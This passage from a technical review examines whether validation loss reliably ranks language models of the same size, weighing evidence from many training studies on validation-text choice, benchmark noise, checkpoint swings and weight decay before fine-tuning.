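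Refitting the law on the selected texts raised the predicted learning rate at 33 million tokens per batch from 0.00051 to 0.00082, an increase of about 60%. Yandex could not identify a single best text, so it averaged the predictions from several of the strongest. The standard deviation of these predictions was 0.00021, about a quarter of their mean, so the predicted best learning rate still varied considerably between texts that all ranked models well. The original prediction was only about one and a half standard deviations below the new one.

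In some cases from the same project, loss and benchmarks improved together. On models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, one change to the attention layers lowered loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. Another lowered loss by about 0.017 and raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 4.9 points. The 42% therefore does not rule out that loss was informative about some of the team's decisions.

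Better validation text also did not solve a separate problem with the proxy models. When Yandex tried the predicted learning rate on the large model, the outputs of the expert layers grew rapidly and the loss spiked, which had not happened in the smaller models. The team reproduced the instability in a model with fewer layers but the full layer width, and fixed it by adding a penalty on large outputs.

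### Why different texts favour different settings

Loss on a mixed validation set is a weighted average of the losses on its parts. Suppose that part d makes up a share w_d of the tokens and that loss on it is lowest at a learning rate η_d. Near that point, the loss on that part is roughly a constant plus a_d × (ln η − ln η_d)², where a_d measures how sharply the loss rises away from the minimum. Adding up the parts and setting the slope to zero gives the best learning rate for the whole set:

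ln η* = Σ (w_d × a_d × ln η_d) / Σ (w_d × a_d)

Each kind of text in a validation set shifts the set's best learning rate towards its own, in proportion to its share of the set and its sensitivity to learning rate. If web text did best at 0.0005 and code at 0.001, with equal sensitivity, the best rate would be 0.00054 for a set of 90% web text and 10% code, and 0.00071 for an even split. A validation set drawn from the training mixture gives most weight to the most plentiful text, usually web pages, but benchmarks often test something else.

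*Paloma*, a benchmark for loss, shows most clearly how much an average can hide. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) collected about 100,000 tokens from each of 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums, academic fields and programming languages, to measure loss on rare domains about as precisely as on common ones. They then trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, changing only the training corpus and removing any training document that overlapped with the evaluation text.

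Three of the corpora came entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model trained on one of them, C4, had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another, which contained arXiv papers with their typesetting code. On the second collection, the model did much worse than if it had guessed evenly among the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 tokens, which would have given a perplexity of about 50,000.

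Its losses on the two collections were about 2.6 and 12.9 nats. If text like the arXiv papers made up 0.1% of a validation set, this complete failure would raise the mean loss by only about 0.01. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also report an average in which every domain counts equally, but one extreme domain can dominate that average.

Common words have a similar effect within a single text. Magnusson and colleagues found that 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's vocabulary accounted for about half of its total loss. The model predicts these frequent tokens relatively well, but they occur so often that their small losses add up. A learning rate that improves the prediction of common words can therefore have the lowest loss in a search even if it makes the model slightly worse at rare technical terms.

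*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows that changing the validation corpus can also reverse which pre-training corpus looks better. In a preliminary analysis, Magnusson and colleagues found that lower loss on a given source went with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. They warn developers against simply finding the domains where loss correlates with performance on a favourite task and then optimising loss on them, since loss may fall only because the training and validation texts share superficial features.

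### Selection and the size of the gain

That warning applies to the validation sets selected at Yandex. The team picked its code sets because loss on them agreed with programming benchmarks, so their high agreement is partly a result of the selection. The team does not report how well these sets rank models that were not used to select them.

How much this inflates the figures depends on the number of models and texts. Suppose a developer tries 50 independent texts, and loss on each is unrelated to benchmark scores. The chance that at least one text puts 90% or more of the model pairs in the right order is about 88% with five models and below 1% with ten. Agreement of 87% to 94% could therefore be mostly luck in a small comparison, but would be very hard to get by luck in a larger one.

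Training runs at the new settings are a better test. Yandex trained four versions of its model from scratch, each on 2 trillion tokens, introducing its changes one at a time, with the new hyperparameters last. The table gives mean scores for each group of benchmarks.

| Configuration | Factual knowledge | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.25 | 68.83 | 74.68 | 53.35 | 63.03 |
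| With new data mixture | 60.08 | 72.77 | 79.20 | 55.75 | 66.95 |
| And new architecture | 61.35 | 72.07 | 81.98 | 59.05 | 68.61 |
| And new hyperparameters | 62.30 | 75.40 | 80.73 | 58.05 | 69.12 |

The new hyperparameters added 0.5 points overall, compared with 3.9 for the data mixture and 1.7 for the architecture. Mathematics improved by 3.3 points, but programming fell by 1.3 and reasoning by 1.0. Of the 13 individual scores, eight rose and five fell. The fall in programming is a problem for the case, because the code validation set had the highest ranking agreement. But it may not mean much, since the group contains only two benchmarks, and the 1.5-point drop on one of them, HumanEval, is two or three problems out of 164. The reasoning result is also unclear, because it averages English and Russian versions of the same benchmark, and the English score fell by 4.1 points while the Russian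 one rose by 2.1.

The ablation also doesn't compare the two kinds of validation text. Yandex says that the new settings beat its baseline but doesn't say how it chose that baseline. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one at the learning rate chosen on the training-mixture set and the other at the learning rate chosen on the selected sets. Without that test, the ranking figures show that the choice of validation text affects how models are ranked, but the benefit to a finished model remains uncertain and probably small.

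### Finding texts whose loss tracks a benchmark

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, developed a systematic way to find such texts without training new models. They took 90 public language models and measured the loss of each, in bits per byte, on pages from 9,841 websites. They also collected the models' benchmark results. For each website j they then computed a coefficient over pairs of models k and l:

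γⱼ = average of sign(yₖ − yₗ) × (rⱼₖ − rⱼₗ)

Here yₖ is the benchmark error of model k, and rⱼₖ is its loss on website j, expressed as a rank from 0 to 1 among the 90 models. The coefficient is high if the models that predict a website badly also do badly on the benchmark. Using ranks stops a few models with extreme losses from distorting it. The coefficient is one third, the average distance between two random ranks, if loss on a website orders the models exactly as the benchmark does, and zero if the two orders are unrelated.

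Thrush and colleagues used the coefficients to choose training data. They added websites in descending order of coefficient until they had enough tokens, then trained a simple classifier on this selection to pick individual pages. The reasoning is that if benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of the losses on different websites, a developer who trains on those websites in the same proportions minimises the expected benchmark error by minimising the training loss.

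They tested this by training models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens each and ranking the data-selection methods on eight benchmarks. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 3.75 for training on unselected text. A hand-built classifier, with the right language filter added for each task, did slightly better at 1.375. This is good evidence that the correlations are more than a product of selection, because data from websites chosen using existing models improved new ones.

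They also announced a second set of experiments in advance, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and a suite of 22 benchmarks. On raw web text the gains were consistent and grew with model size. On text that other researchers had already filtered heavily, there was no gain, probably because loss on almost any of the websites in it ordered the 90 models nearly as the benchmarks did, which left little basis for choosing between the websites. The coefficients in the filtered text ran from 0.23 to 0.33, where the maximum is one third, and the great majority were above 0.29. In the raw text the lowest coefficient was −0.07.

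This seems to contradict the 42% at Yandex, but the 90 public models vary widely in size and training, unlike the candidates in a hyperparameter search. A search would need coefficients recalculated on models of the same size trained with different settings, because loss on a website's text may distinguish a large model from a small one without distinguishing between two good learning rates.

Thrush and colleagues tested their predictions on held-out models, a fifth of the sample at a time. The predicted order was generally accurate, even for models with unusual architectures, but less so for models trained on unusual data, such as code, many languages or text generated by GPT-4. The training mixture can therefore change the relation between loss and capability even when the validation text stays fixed, which also matters to developers who compare mixtures by loss on one fixed set.

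Another approach is to write the validation text. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group grouped 16 benchmarks into six areas, such as knowledge, coding and reasoning. A language model extracted the concepts behind the benchmark questions, and a search tool found web passages about them. A second model discarded irrelevant passages, and the first rewrote the rest as explanations, questions and worked solutions. This produced 86,102 samples.

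They fitted a curve from loss on each area's samples to the average benchmark score in that area, using a range of open models. For knowledge, the typical error was about 2.6 percentage points. It was 4.8 points using only the retrieved web passages, and 8.5 using the benchmark questions with correct answers filled in. Loss on the benchmark's own text was the worst predictor of the three, although benchmark data had done very well at Yandex. Some open models may have seen the questions during training, which would lower their loss without an equal gain in knowledge and could explain the poor fit.

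Sun and colleagues also trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. Loss on text like the training data jumped at the switch, so a curve fitted to the first half to predict benchmark scores from loss was no longer accurate in the second. Loss on the rewritten samples kept the same relation to the scores throughout. This makes it useful for monitoring a long run, but the experiments did not include a search over learning rates or batch sizes. The samples also come from the same benchmarks used to evaluate them, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the samples may inherit the benchmarks' biases.

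A single matched text may not be enough. According to *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), predicting benchmark scores accurately from loss took more than 200 validation sets. To get enough data points from fewer training runs, the method uses many checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each run. But checkpoints from one run differ mainly in how long the model has trained, so a formula that fits them well may not distinguish between two finished models with different settings.

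### Abilities that the available texts do not reveal

Matching the validation text to an ability works only if there is some text on which loss reflects that ability. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an apparent failure of loss on general text in *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models*. They continued training a 9-billion-parameter base model on a mixture of protein tasks and ordinary text, changing only the tokenizer that converts protein structures into tokens. Seven of the resulting models had losses on general text within about 0.003 of each other (2.1663 to 2.1695), but their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge and reasoning, ranged from 72.6% to 76.3%.

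This evidence is weaker than it looks because the losses were training losses and the test had only 350 questions. The difference between the best and worst models was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Seven equally capable models, each tested on its own 350 questions, would typically differ by about six points from best to worst. These models answered the same questions, which reduces the noise, but they may still have been equally capable, as their losses suggested. The extra training had a clearer effect on the average length of the models' written reasoning, which fell from 661 tokens to between 331 and 379. Loss on existing text is a poor way to detect such a change because it does not measure what a model writes by itself.

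The evidence on long documents is much stronger. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, with the same tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. The models differed in small architectural choices, such as how they normalise values inside the attention layers and whether some layers can attend only to nearby text. The researchers then trained each model on another 10 billion tokens of long documents so it could handle longer inputs. On HELMET, a benchmark of tasks over long texts, the models' scores with 32,000-token inputs ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

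The models therefore had the same size and data, like candidates in a hyperparameter search, and they differed greatly in capability. The table shows how well several measures predicted the HELMET scores. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line fit explains.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pre-training | 0.29 |
| Loss on Wikipedia articles, the best of 11 held-out texts | 0.39 |
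| Loss on academic papers and code | 0.01 to 0.20 |
| Loss on correct answers to 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| HELMET score on 8,000-token inputs, before the extra training | 0.32 |
| Loss at the end of training on long documents | 0.06 |
| Number of harmful architectural choices | 0.67 |

None of the losses predicted the scores as well as a count of four architectural choices that tend to hurt long-document performance. Changing the validation text would not have helped much, since the best of 11 texts explained only 39% of the variation, and some of its lead over the others is probably luck. It is also unclear why Wikipedia articles should predict the scores better than academic papers, which contain more references to distant passages. Random initialisation doesn't explain the result either, since the long-document scores of models that differed only in their starting parameters varied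 by 7.7% of the full range on average and 17% at most.

Even loss on long documents was nearly useless, with an R² of 0.06, probably because a model can predict most tokens in a long document from the few sentences before them. Bertsch and colleagues also used LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only the tokens that depend on distant text, and it agreed closely with the long-document benchmarks. So loss could be a good guide, but only if they chose individual tokens as well as documents, and they could measure it only after the extra training.

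Developers can instead extend a trial model to long documents early. Bertsch and colleagues did this with two architectures at several points in a longer run. The gap between them was already clear at 140 billion tokens and persisted at 2 trillion. More training on long documents did not remove such differences. The worst architecture scored lower after 50 billion tokens of this training than a Llama-style model did after 1 billion.

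## The case that loss cannot rank models of the same size

A third group of researchers doubts that loss on any text can identify the more capable candidates, in which case better validation text would not help. They argue that among models of the same size, the one with the lower loss is often no more capable than the others and sometimes less capable, though they accept that loss falls and capability rises as models grow.

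### Equal loss, unequal results

Validation loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to tokens. Two models can arrive at the same probabilities through different internal computations, which affect how well each learns a new task. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Tay and colleagues that a deep, narrow transformer did better on downstream tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same pre-training loss. Liu and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models that shared an architecture.

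They generated artificial text from a random grammar, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196. They pre-trained masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and then trained a simple linear classifier on each model's internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
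|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that also aims to harm downstream results | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact probabilities from the grammar | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row uses the true probabilities as its representation instead of a trained network's, so it has the lowest possible loss, yet it did worst on both tasks. Ordinary changes to training also raised accuracy with little or no fall in loss. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling, and enlarging models whose loss was already near the minimum raised accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 points on three artificial datasets.

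Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, Tr H, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all parameters, so a smaller trace means a flatter solution. At a minimum, the random noise in the gradient is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and this noise gradually pushes the parameters out of sharp minima. For plain stochastic gradient descent with batch size B, they proved that the parameters θ drift along the set of equally good solutions according to

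dθ/dt = −(1/4B) × ∇ Tr H(θ)

where each update at learning rate η advances t by η². A higher learning rate or a smaller batch therefore speeds up the drift towards flat solutions, although the loss stays the same. On a third task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the model trained to do badly downstream.

These results show that models with the same architecture and the same loss can differ in capability. How much this matters in practice is less clear, because the effect was strongest near the lowest possible loss, and language models trained on real text do not get close to it.

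### Trends that change with the benchmark and the validation text

The next challenge came from models trained on real text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, researchers at New York University reanalyzed results from Gadre and colleagues, whose law links validation loss to average error on 17 benchmarks. They plotted accuracy against loss separately for all 46 tasks. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit such a law. On each of the other 28, scores either fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely, or showed no trend.

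These models ranged from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If loss does not predict scores on a task across that range, it is unlikely to rank two similar models on that task. However, the 39% figure depends partly on which models were tested. Small models score near chance on hard tasks, so a task can show no trend simply because most of the models are too weak for it. Scores that are irregular on individual tasks can also have a smooth average, and Gadre and colleagues forecast the average.

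The researchers also measured the same models' loss on a second validation text, a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama scored the same at a given loss when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models appeared much better when it was code. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better than the C4 models when the validation text was C4 and worse when it was code.

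A third analysis compared two independent sets of models on ten shared benchmarks. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, accuracy showed a relation to loss in the first set but not in the second. The models in the second set had 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and their losses covered too narrow a range for the trend to be visible.

### Why the relation weakens among similar models

The BoolQ result is an example of what statisticians call range restriction. A correlation depends on how widely the models differ as well as on how strongly loss affects scores. Suppose that a model's benchmark score is

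S = a − k × L + e

where L is validation loss, k is the number of points gained per nat of loss and e is random error in the score. If the losses of the models have standard deviation σ_L and the error has standard deviation σ_e, the correlation between lower loss and higher score is

r = k σ_L / √(k² σ_L² + σ_e²)

When the models have very different losses, the first term under the root dominates and r is close to 1. As the losses get closer together, k σ_L shrinks but σ_e stays the same, so r falls towards zero.

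In the data augmentation study by Chen and colleagues, a difference of 0.05 in loss went with one or two points of accuracy, which puts k roughly between 20 and 40. The table below uses 30 and assumes an error of one point, which is about the sampling error for a model that gets 60% of 2,400 questions right. For normally distributed values, the share of pairs that loss and score put in the same order is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

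| Standard deviation of loss | Resulting spread in true scores | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 points | 0.998 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 points | 0.83 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 points | 0.29 | 59% |
| 0.005 | 0.15 points | 0.15 | 55% |

Loss has the same effect on capability in every row. The first row resembles a study of models of many sizes, and the last two resemble the final candidates in a hyperparameter search. A near-perfect correlation across sizes can therefore occur alongside near-chance ranking agreement among models with similar losses, and poor agreement among those models doesn't show that loss has stopped affecting capability. Random error can only pull the expected agreement down to 50%, so agreement well below that needs another explanation.

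### Fifty models with a billion parameters

A team led from Google DeepMind found agreement well below 50% between pre-training loss and performance after fine-tuning (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025, *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*). They trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, varying the learning rate, data mixture, data filtering and training objective. They then fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory.

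For each of the 1,225 pairs among the 50 models, Zeng and colleagues checked whether the model that looked better before fine-tuning also scored higher afterwards. They compared the models before fine-tuning by validation loss on the Pile, a public collection of varied text, by loss on filling in short hidden spans of text, and by score on the retrieval questions when the prompt included five solved examples. The table gives the share of pairs that each measure ordered correctly.

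| Measure on the base model | Commonsense | Retrieved document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Loss on hidden spans | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Score on retrieval questions with examples | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |

A developer who always chose the model with the lower validation loss would have been wrong about two times in three. If loss were unrelated to the scores, the share of correct choices among 50 models would usually be within about five points of 50%, so these results are 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations below chance.

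Zeng and colleagues then trained a classifier, built from decision trees, to predict the better model in each pair from five measures, including validation loss. Its inputs were the two models' values on each measure, with their difference and product. They trained it on 30 randomly chosen models and tested it on pairs from the other 20, and repeated this 20 times. The classifier chose the better model in 75.3% of commonsense pairs, 72.7% of retrieval pairs and 75.3% of memory pairs. Validation loss alone did so in 30.6%, 36.6% and 33.1% of the same pairs. A classifier trained on one group of tasks was nearly as accurate on the others.

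The classifier's accuracy was close to chance on the fifth of model pairs with the most similar scores and about 90% on the fifth with the largest differences, while validation loss became less accurate as the differences grew. The best model was always among the top seven or eight in a ranking built from the classifier's predictions. A developer could use the classifier to decide which candidates to fine-tune, but not to make the final choice.

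The main weakness of the experiment is that 35 of the 50 variants trained on objectives other than plain next-token prediction, or on a mixture of objectives. A model that learns to fill in hidden spans gets worse at predicting the next token, but it may still respond well to fine-tuning. Developers tuning a learning rate or weight decay are not choosing between training objectives.

Zeng and colleagues published results for each model, so the 15 variants trained only on next-token prediction can be checked separately. Two of these match two others in every column, leaving 13 distinct models. With ties and one memory score of 0.15% that must be an error excluded, validation loss ordered 29% of pairs correctly on commonsense, 49% on retrieval and 33% on memory. Unusual training objectives are therefore not the whole explanation for the poor rankings. But with 13 models, an uninformative measure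 would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so this comparison is only weak evidence that loss misleads.

The learning rates give a clearer pattern. Zeng and colleagues trained models with seven objectives, trying five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 for each. For every objective, the model trained at the highest rate had a higher validation loss than the one trained at the lowest, but after fine-tuning it scored higher on all three groups of tasks. With next-token prediction alone, going from the lowest rate to the highest improved commonsense from 69.8% to 70.9%, retrieval from 47.3% to 48.4% and memory from 35.6% to 38.6%. Benchmark noise would not produce the same result in all 21 comparisons.

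The published formulas put the loss-minimising learning rate for a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens between 0.0006 and 0.0021. In this sweep, however, loss with next-token prediction was lowest at 0.0001, the smallest rate tested. Zeng and colleagues describe their method as "continuous pre-training", which may mean that the variants started from a shared, partly trained model. A very low rate would then have preserved whatever that model already did well. The models were also trained on SlimPajama but validated on the Pile, so the validation data did not match the training mixture. A search that trains each model from scratch may not have the same conflict between loss and capability.

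### Lower training loss without better scores

A more recent example comes from ByteDance. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) propose Keel, a transformer design for very deep networks. While testing it, they found two cases in which the model with the lower training loss did no better on benchmarks. Training loss should be close to validation loss if the model sees each token once, but they give the losses only as curves and do not test whether the same gaps appear on validation text.

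In the first case, Chen and Wei compared a deep, narrow version of a standard transformer with a shallow, wide one, each with about 3 billion parameters and trained on 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but it averaged 52.2 on 14 benchmarks, against 52.3 for the deep one. The deep model was better at school mathematics (38.1 against 35.3 on GSM8K), while the wide one was ahead on eight of the 14. Chen and Wei describe the wide model as slightly worse, but a gap of 0.1 points supports only the claim that its lower loss brought no visible benefit. The two models also had different peak learning rates.

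In the second case, Keel had a slightly higher training loss than a standard model of the same shape at the same learning rate, but scored about a point higher on average. All of that advantage came from CommonsenseQA and two Chinese-language knowledge benchmarks. The two models were level on average across the other 11 benchmarks. The result may reflect a real difference in particular skills, but it is weak evidence of a difference in general capability.

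### How many questions a small gap needs

Defenders of validation loss can reply that many of these disagreements are noise in the benchmarks. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, a study of models trained several times over the same text, Min (2026) found it much harder to draw conclusions from benchmark scores than from validation loss, because accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably from one checkpoint to the next, particularly in small models.

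A calculation shows how serious the problem is. If 0.05 of loss is worth one to two points of accuracy, a gap of 0.01 between two candidates is worth only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Suppose that both models answer about a share p of the questions correctly and that each answers its own random sample of n questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For a true difference δ to equal two standard errors, the number of questions must be

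n = 8p(1 − p)/δ²

If two models each answer about 60% of questions correctly and their true accuracies differ by 0.3 points, a benchmark needs about 213,000 questions for that difference to equal two standard errors, assuming the errors in their scores are independent. MMLU, one of the larger benchmarks in common use, has about 14,000. Even with 213,000 questions, a developer using a two-standard-error threshold would detect the difference only about half the time, because the measured difference would be as likely to fall below the threshold as above it.

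Validation loss can detect much smaller differences. Min trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of one billion tokens each. At a batch size of 64 sequences, the standard deviation of the validation loss across samples was 0.00075, so a gap of 0.01 between two runs would be easy to detect. At 256 sequences, the standard deviation was 0.0032, so the same gap would be only about twice the standard error of the difference between the runs.

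Two runs of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, show how little information a benchmark can add when losses are nearly equal. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) compared the original model with one from a second run, in which they changed 1.8% of the training tokens to carry out ten experiments at once. Both runs started from the same random parameters and, apart from those changes, used the same 210 billion tokens in the same order.

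| Model | Validation loss | Accuracy on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2.6088 | 55.51% |
| Data with 1.8% of tokens changed | 2.6100 | 55.15% |

The model with the lower loss also has the higher accuracy, but this is not evidence that loss ranks the two correctly. At one to two points of accuracy per 0.05 of loss, the loss gap of 0.0012 corresponds to a difference of 0.02 to 0.05 points. The measured difference is 0.36 points, or 36 questions, which is about half the standard error of 0.70 points for unpaired samples. Confirming a true difference of 0.04 points would take about 12 million questions. If the model with the higher loss had scored better, that would not have been evidence against loss either.

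### Ways to reduce the noise

Developers need fewer questions than the unpaired calculation suggests, because in practice both models answer the same ones. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference between their scores. If exactly one model is right on a share d of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n), and the number of questions needed falls to 4d/δ². The table compares the two methods for models that are about 60% accurate, assuming d = 10% for the paired test.

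| True difference | Questions, unpaired | Questions, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 480,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.3 points | 213,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.4 points | 120,000 | 25,000 |

A paired test removes much of the error from the choice of questions, but none of the randomness in training. Two runs with identical hyperparameters get different scores if they start from different parameters or see the data in a different order. To study this, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 more one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Scores also vary between checkpoints within a run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one such model, ARC-Challenge accuracy ranged over 1.7 points, several times the differences in the table above.

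Across benchmarks, the variation between late checkpoints closely tracked the variation between runs with different starting parameters (R² = 0.82) or data orders (R² = 0.86). Developers can therefore estimate training noise from checkpoints they already have instead of repeating runs. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores among comparable models by this noise to get each benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio. They then tested whether 25 small models, each trained on a different corpus, ranked in the same order as larger models trained on the same corpora. The rankings agreed more closely on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio (a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks).

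They propose several ways to raise the signal-to-noise ratio. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised the agreement between small and large models from 68.9% to 71.3% for the mean of all 30 benchmarks. Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark can also help. A selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects ranked the models better than the full set did. Averaging over tasks cancels independent errors, but a larger suite is not always better. The 30-benchmark mean had a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.0, while ARC-Easy alone had 21.0, because the mean included tasks that were almost pure noise for models this small.

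Replacing accuracy with the likelihood of the correct answer, in bits per byte, gave the largest gain, raising the ratio for the 30-benchmark mean from 10.0 to 31.5. On a set of hard mathematics problems, agreement between small and large models rose from 51.0%, about chance, to 90.0%. But a likelihood score is a next-token loss, so it cannot show whether a lower loss means more correct answers.

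Min found that bits per byte gave smoother curves than accuracy. She also found that wherever a benchmark's curve over batch size was smooth, its best batch size was close to 64, as it was for validation loss. This supports the view that much of the apparent disagreement between validation loss and benchmarks is noise.

She also found an exception involving DiLoCo, a method in which several workers each update their own copy of the model (32 times here) before combining the results. The table compares DiLoCo with ordinary training at a smaller batch size, for 1.5-billion-parameter models after 5,722 updates.

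| Measure | Ordinary training, batch of 512 | DiLoCo, batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 3.091 | 3.128 |
| HellaSwag, bits per byte | 0.8980 | 0.9029 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Mean accuracy on eight benchmarks | 45.7% | 47.0% |

Given the usual relationship between loss and accuracy, the DiLoCo model's higher loss should have lowered its accuracy by about one point, but its HellaSwag accuracy was five points higher. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, and sampling noise cannot explain the gain. DiLoCo also beat the better of the two ordinary runs on HellaSwag accuracy by 1.7 to 3.1 points at the three smaller numbers of updates. At 5,722 updates, the model with the lower validation loss also had the better bits per byte, but the other model had the higher accuracy. A developer who used only likelihood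 scores to reduce noise would not have seen the disagreement.

Min considers the DiLoCo result promising but inconclusive, and she calls it one of the few settings in which loss and downstream results consistently led to different conclusions. It shows why noise is only a partial reply. The equation for S needs another term, u, for real capability that validation loss does not capture:

S = a − k × L + u + e

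More questions, paired tests and averaging reduce the measurement noise e, but not u, the part of a model's score that loss doesn't predict. If u varies little between candidates, a developer should trust loss over a noisy benchmark. If u varies by more than the few tenths of a point that a small gap in loss corresponds to, the setting with the lowest loss will often not be the best one, however carefully the developer measures loss. Bertsch and colleagues found that long-document scores differed by up to 26.5 points among models of one size, far more than random initialisation could explain, so u can be very large for a particular skill.

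### Swings between checkpoints

The most striking evidence that loss misses real changes in capability comes from single training runs. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints of open models on small tasks where a superficial pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one task, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by "68 - 60". A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of the correct 8.

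The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% on this task after 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Loss kept falling gradually during pre-training. Wen and colleagues found similar swings on other tasks, including trick questions with an intuitive wrong answer and true statements that sound false. Larger models switched to the better behaviour sooner and held it more steadily, but they swung in the same way on harder tasks.

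Wen and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations for the swings. They compared the probabilities of the tempting and correct answers, so the model did not have to produce an answer in a particular format. A single further update on a random document barely changed the probabilities, even at a large learning rate, so the checkpoints were not saved during a brief fluctuation. Merging five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determine which one prevails.

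These swings are too large to be sampling error, but they do not overturn the case for loss. On ten ordinary datasets, covering sentiment, topics, mathematics and general knowledge, accuracy changed smoothly throughout pre-training. The swings also rarely coincided, and a checkpoint that did badly on one task often did well on another, so averaging over many tasks would hide most of the swings. For a developer comparing settings, part of this variation is noise, because a run can happen to end on a good checkpoint without its learning rate being better. That is a reason to compare several late checkpoints from each run.

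Loss can mislead a developer choosing which checkpoint to fine-tune. Wen and colleagues used their tasks to pick two OLMo 3 checkpoints, one that did consistently well, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did consistently badly, at 4.9 trillion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint did much better on science questions it had not trained on. After general fine-tuning, it was also more resistant to attempts to make it produce harmful answers by writing the start of its reply for it. It beat the final pre-training checkpoint on both tests, although further pre-training had improved performance on tasks like those used in fine-tuning. The comparison covers only a few checkpoints from one run, and Wen and colleagues chose the main pair for their extreme scores. But a developer who followed the falling loss would have preferred the checkpoint at 4.9 trillion tokens to the one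 at 4.5 trillion.

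## Learning rate and weight decay when the model will be fine-tuned

Developers usually fine-tune a base model before anyone uses it, so they care whether the learning rate and weight decay with the lowest validation loss also produce the best fine-tuned model.

Plasticity is a trained model's ability to learn from further training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trains small models, including ones with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, on several languages and then on Vietnamese. It measures plasticity as the total validation loss over the Vietnamese training, divided by the total for a model trained only on Vietnamese. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser measure, the model's score on a task after fine-tuning on it. This score depends on both what the base model already knew and how well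 it learned, but it is closer to what a developer wants to know.

### Weight decay

Han and colleagues trained five groups of models, varying only weight decay within each group. They fine-tuned the models on six datasets of worked solutions, each with 54,000 to 395,000 examples, covering mathematics, medicine, biomedical research, reading comprehension and mixed academic subjects. They then had the models write out solutions to test questions and checked the answers.

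| Base model | Training tokens | Weight decays tried | Best for validation loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 10 billion | Ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 billion | Ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 80 billion | 0, 0.1 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5B | 30 billion | Eleven, from 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
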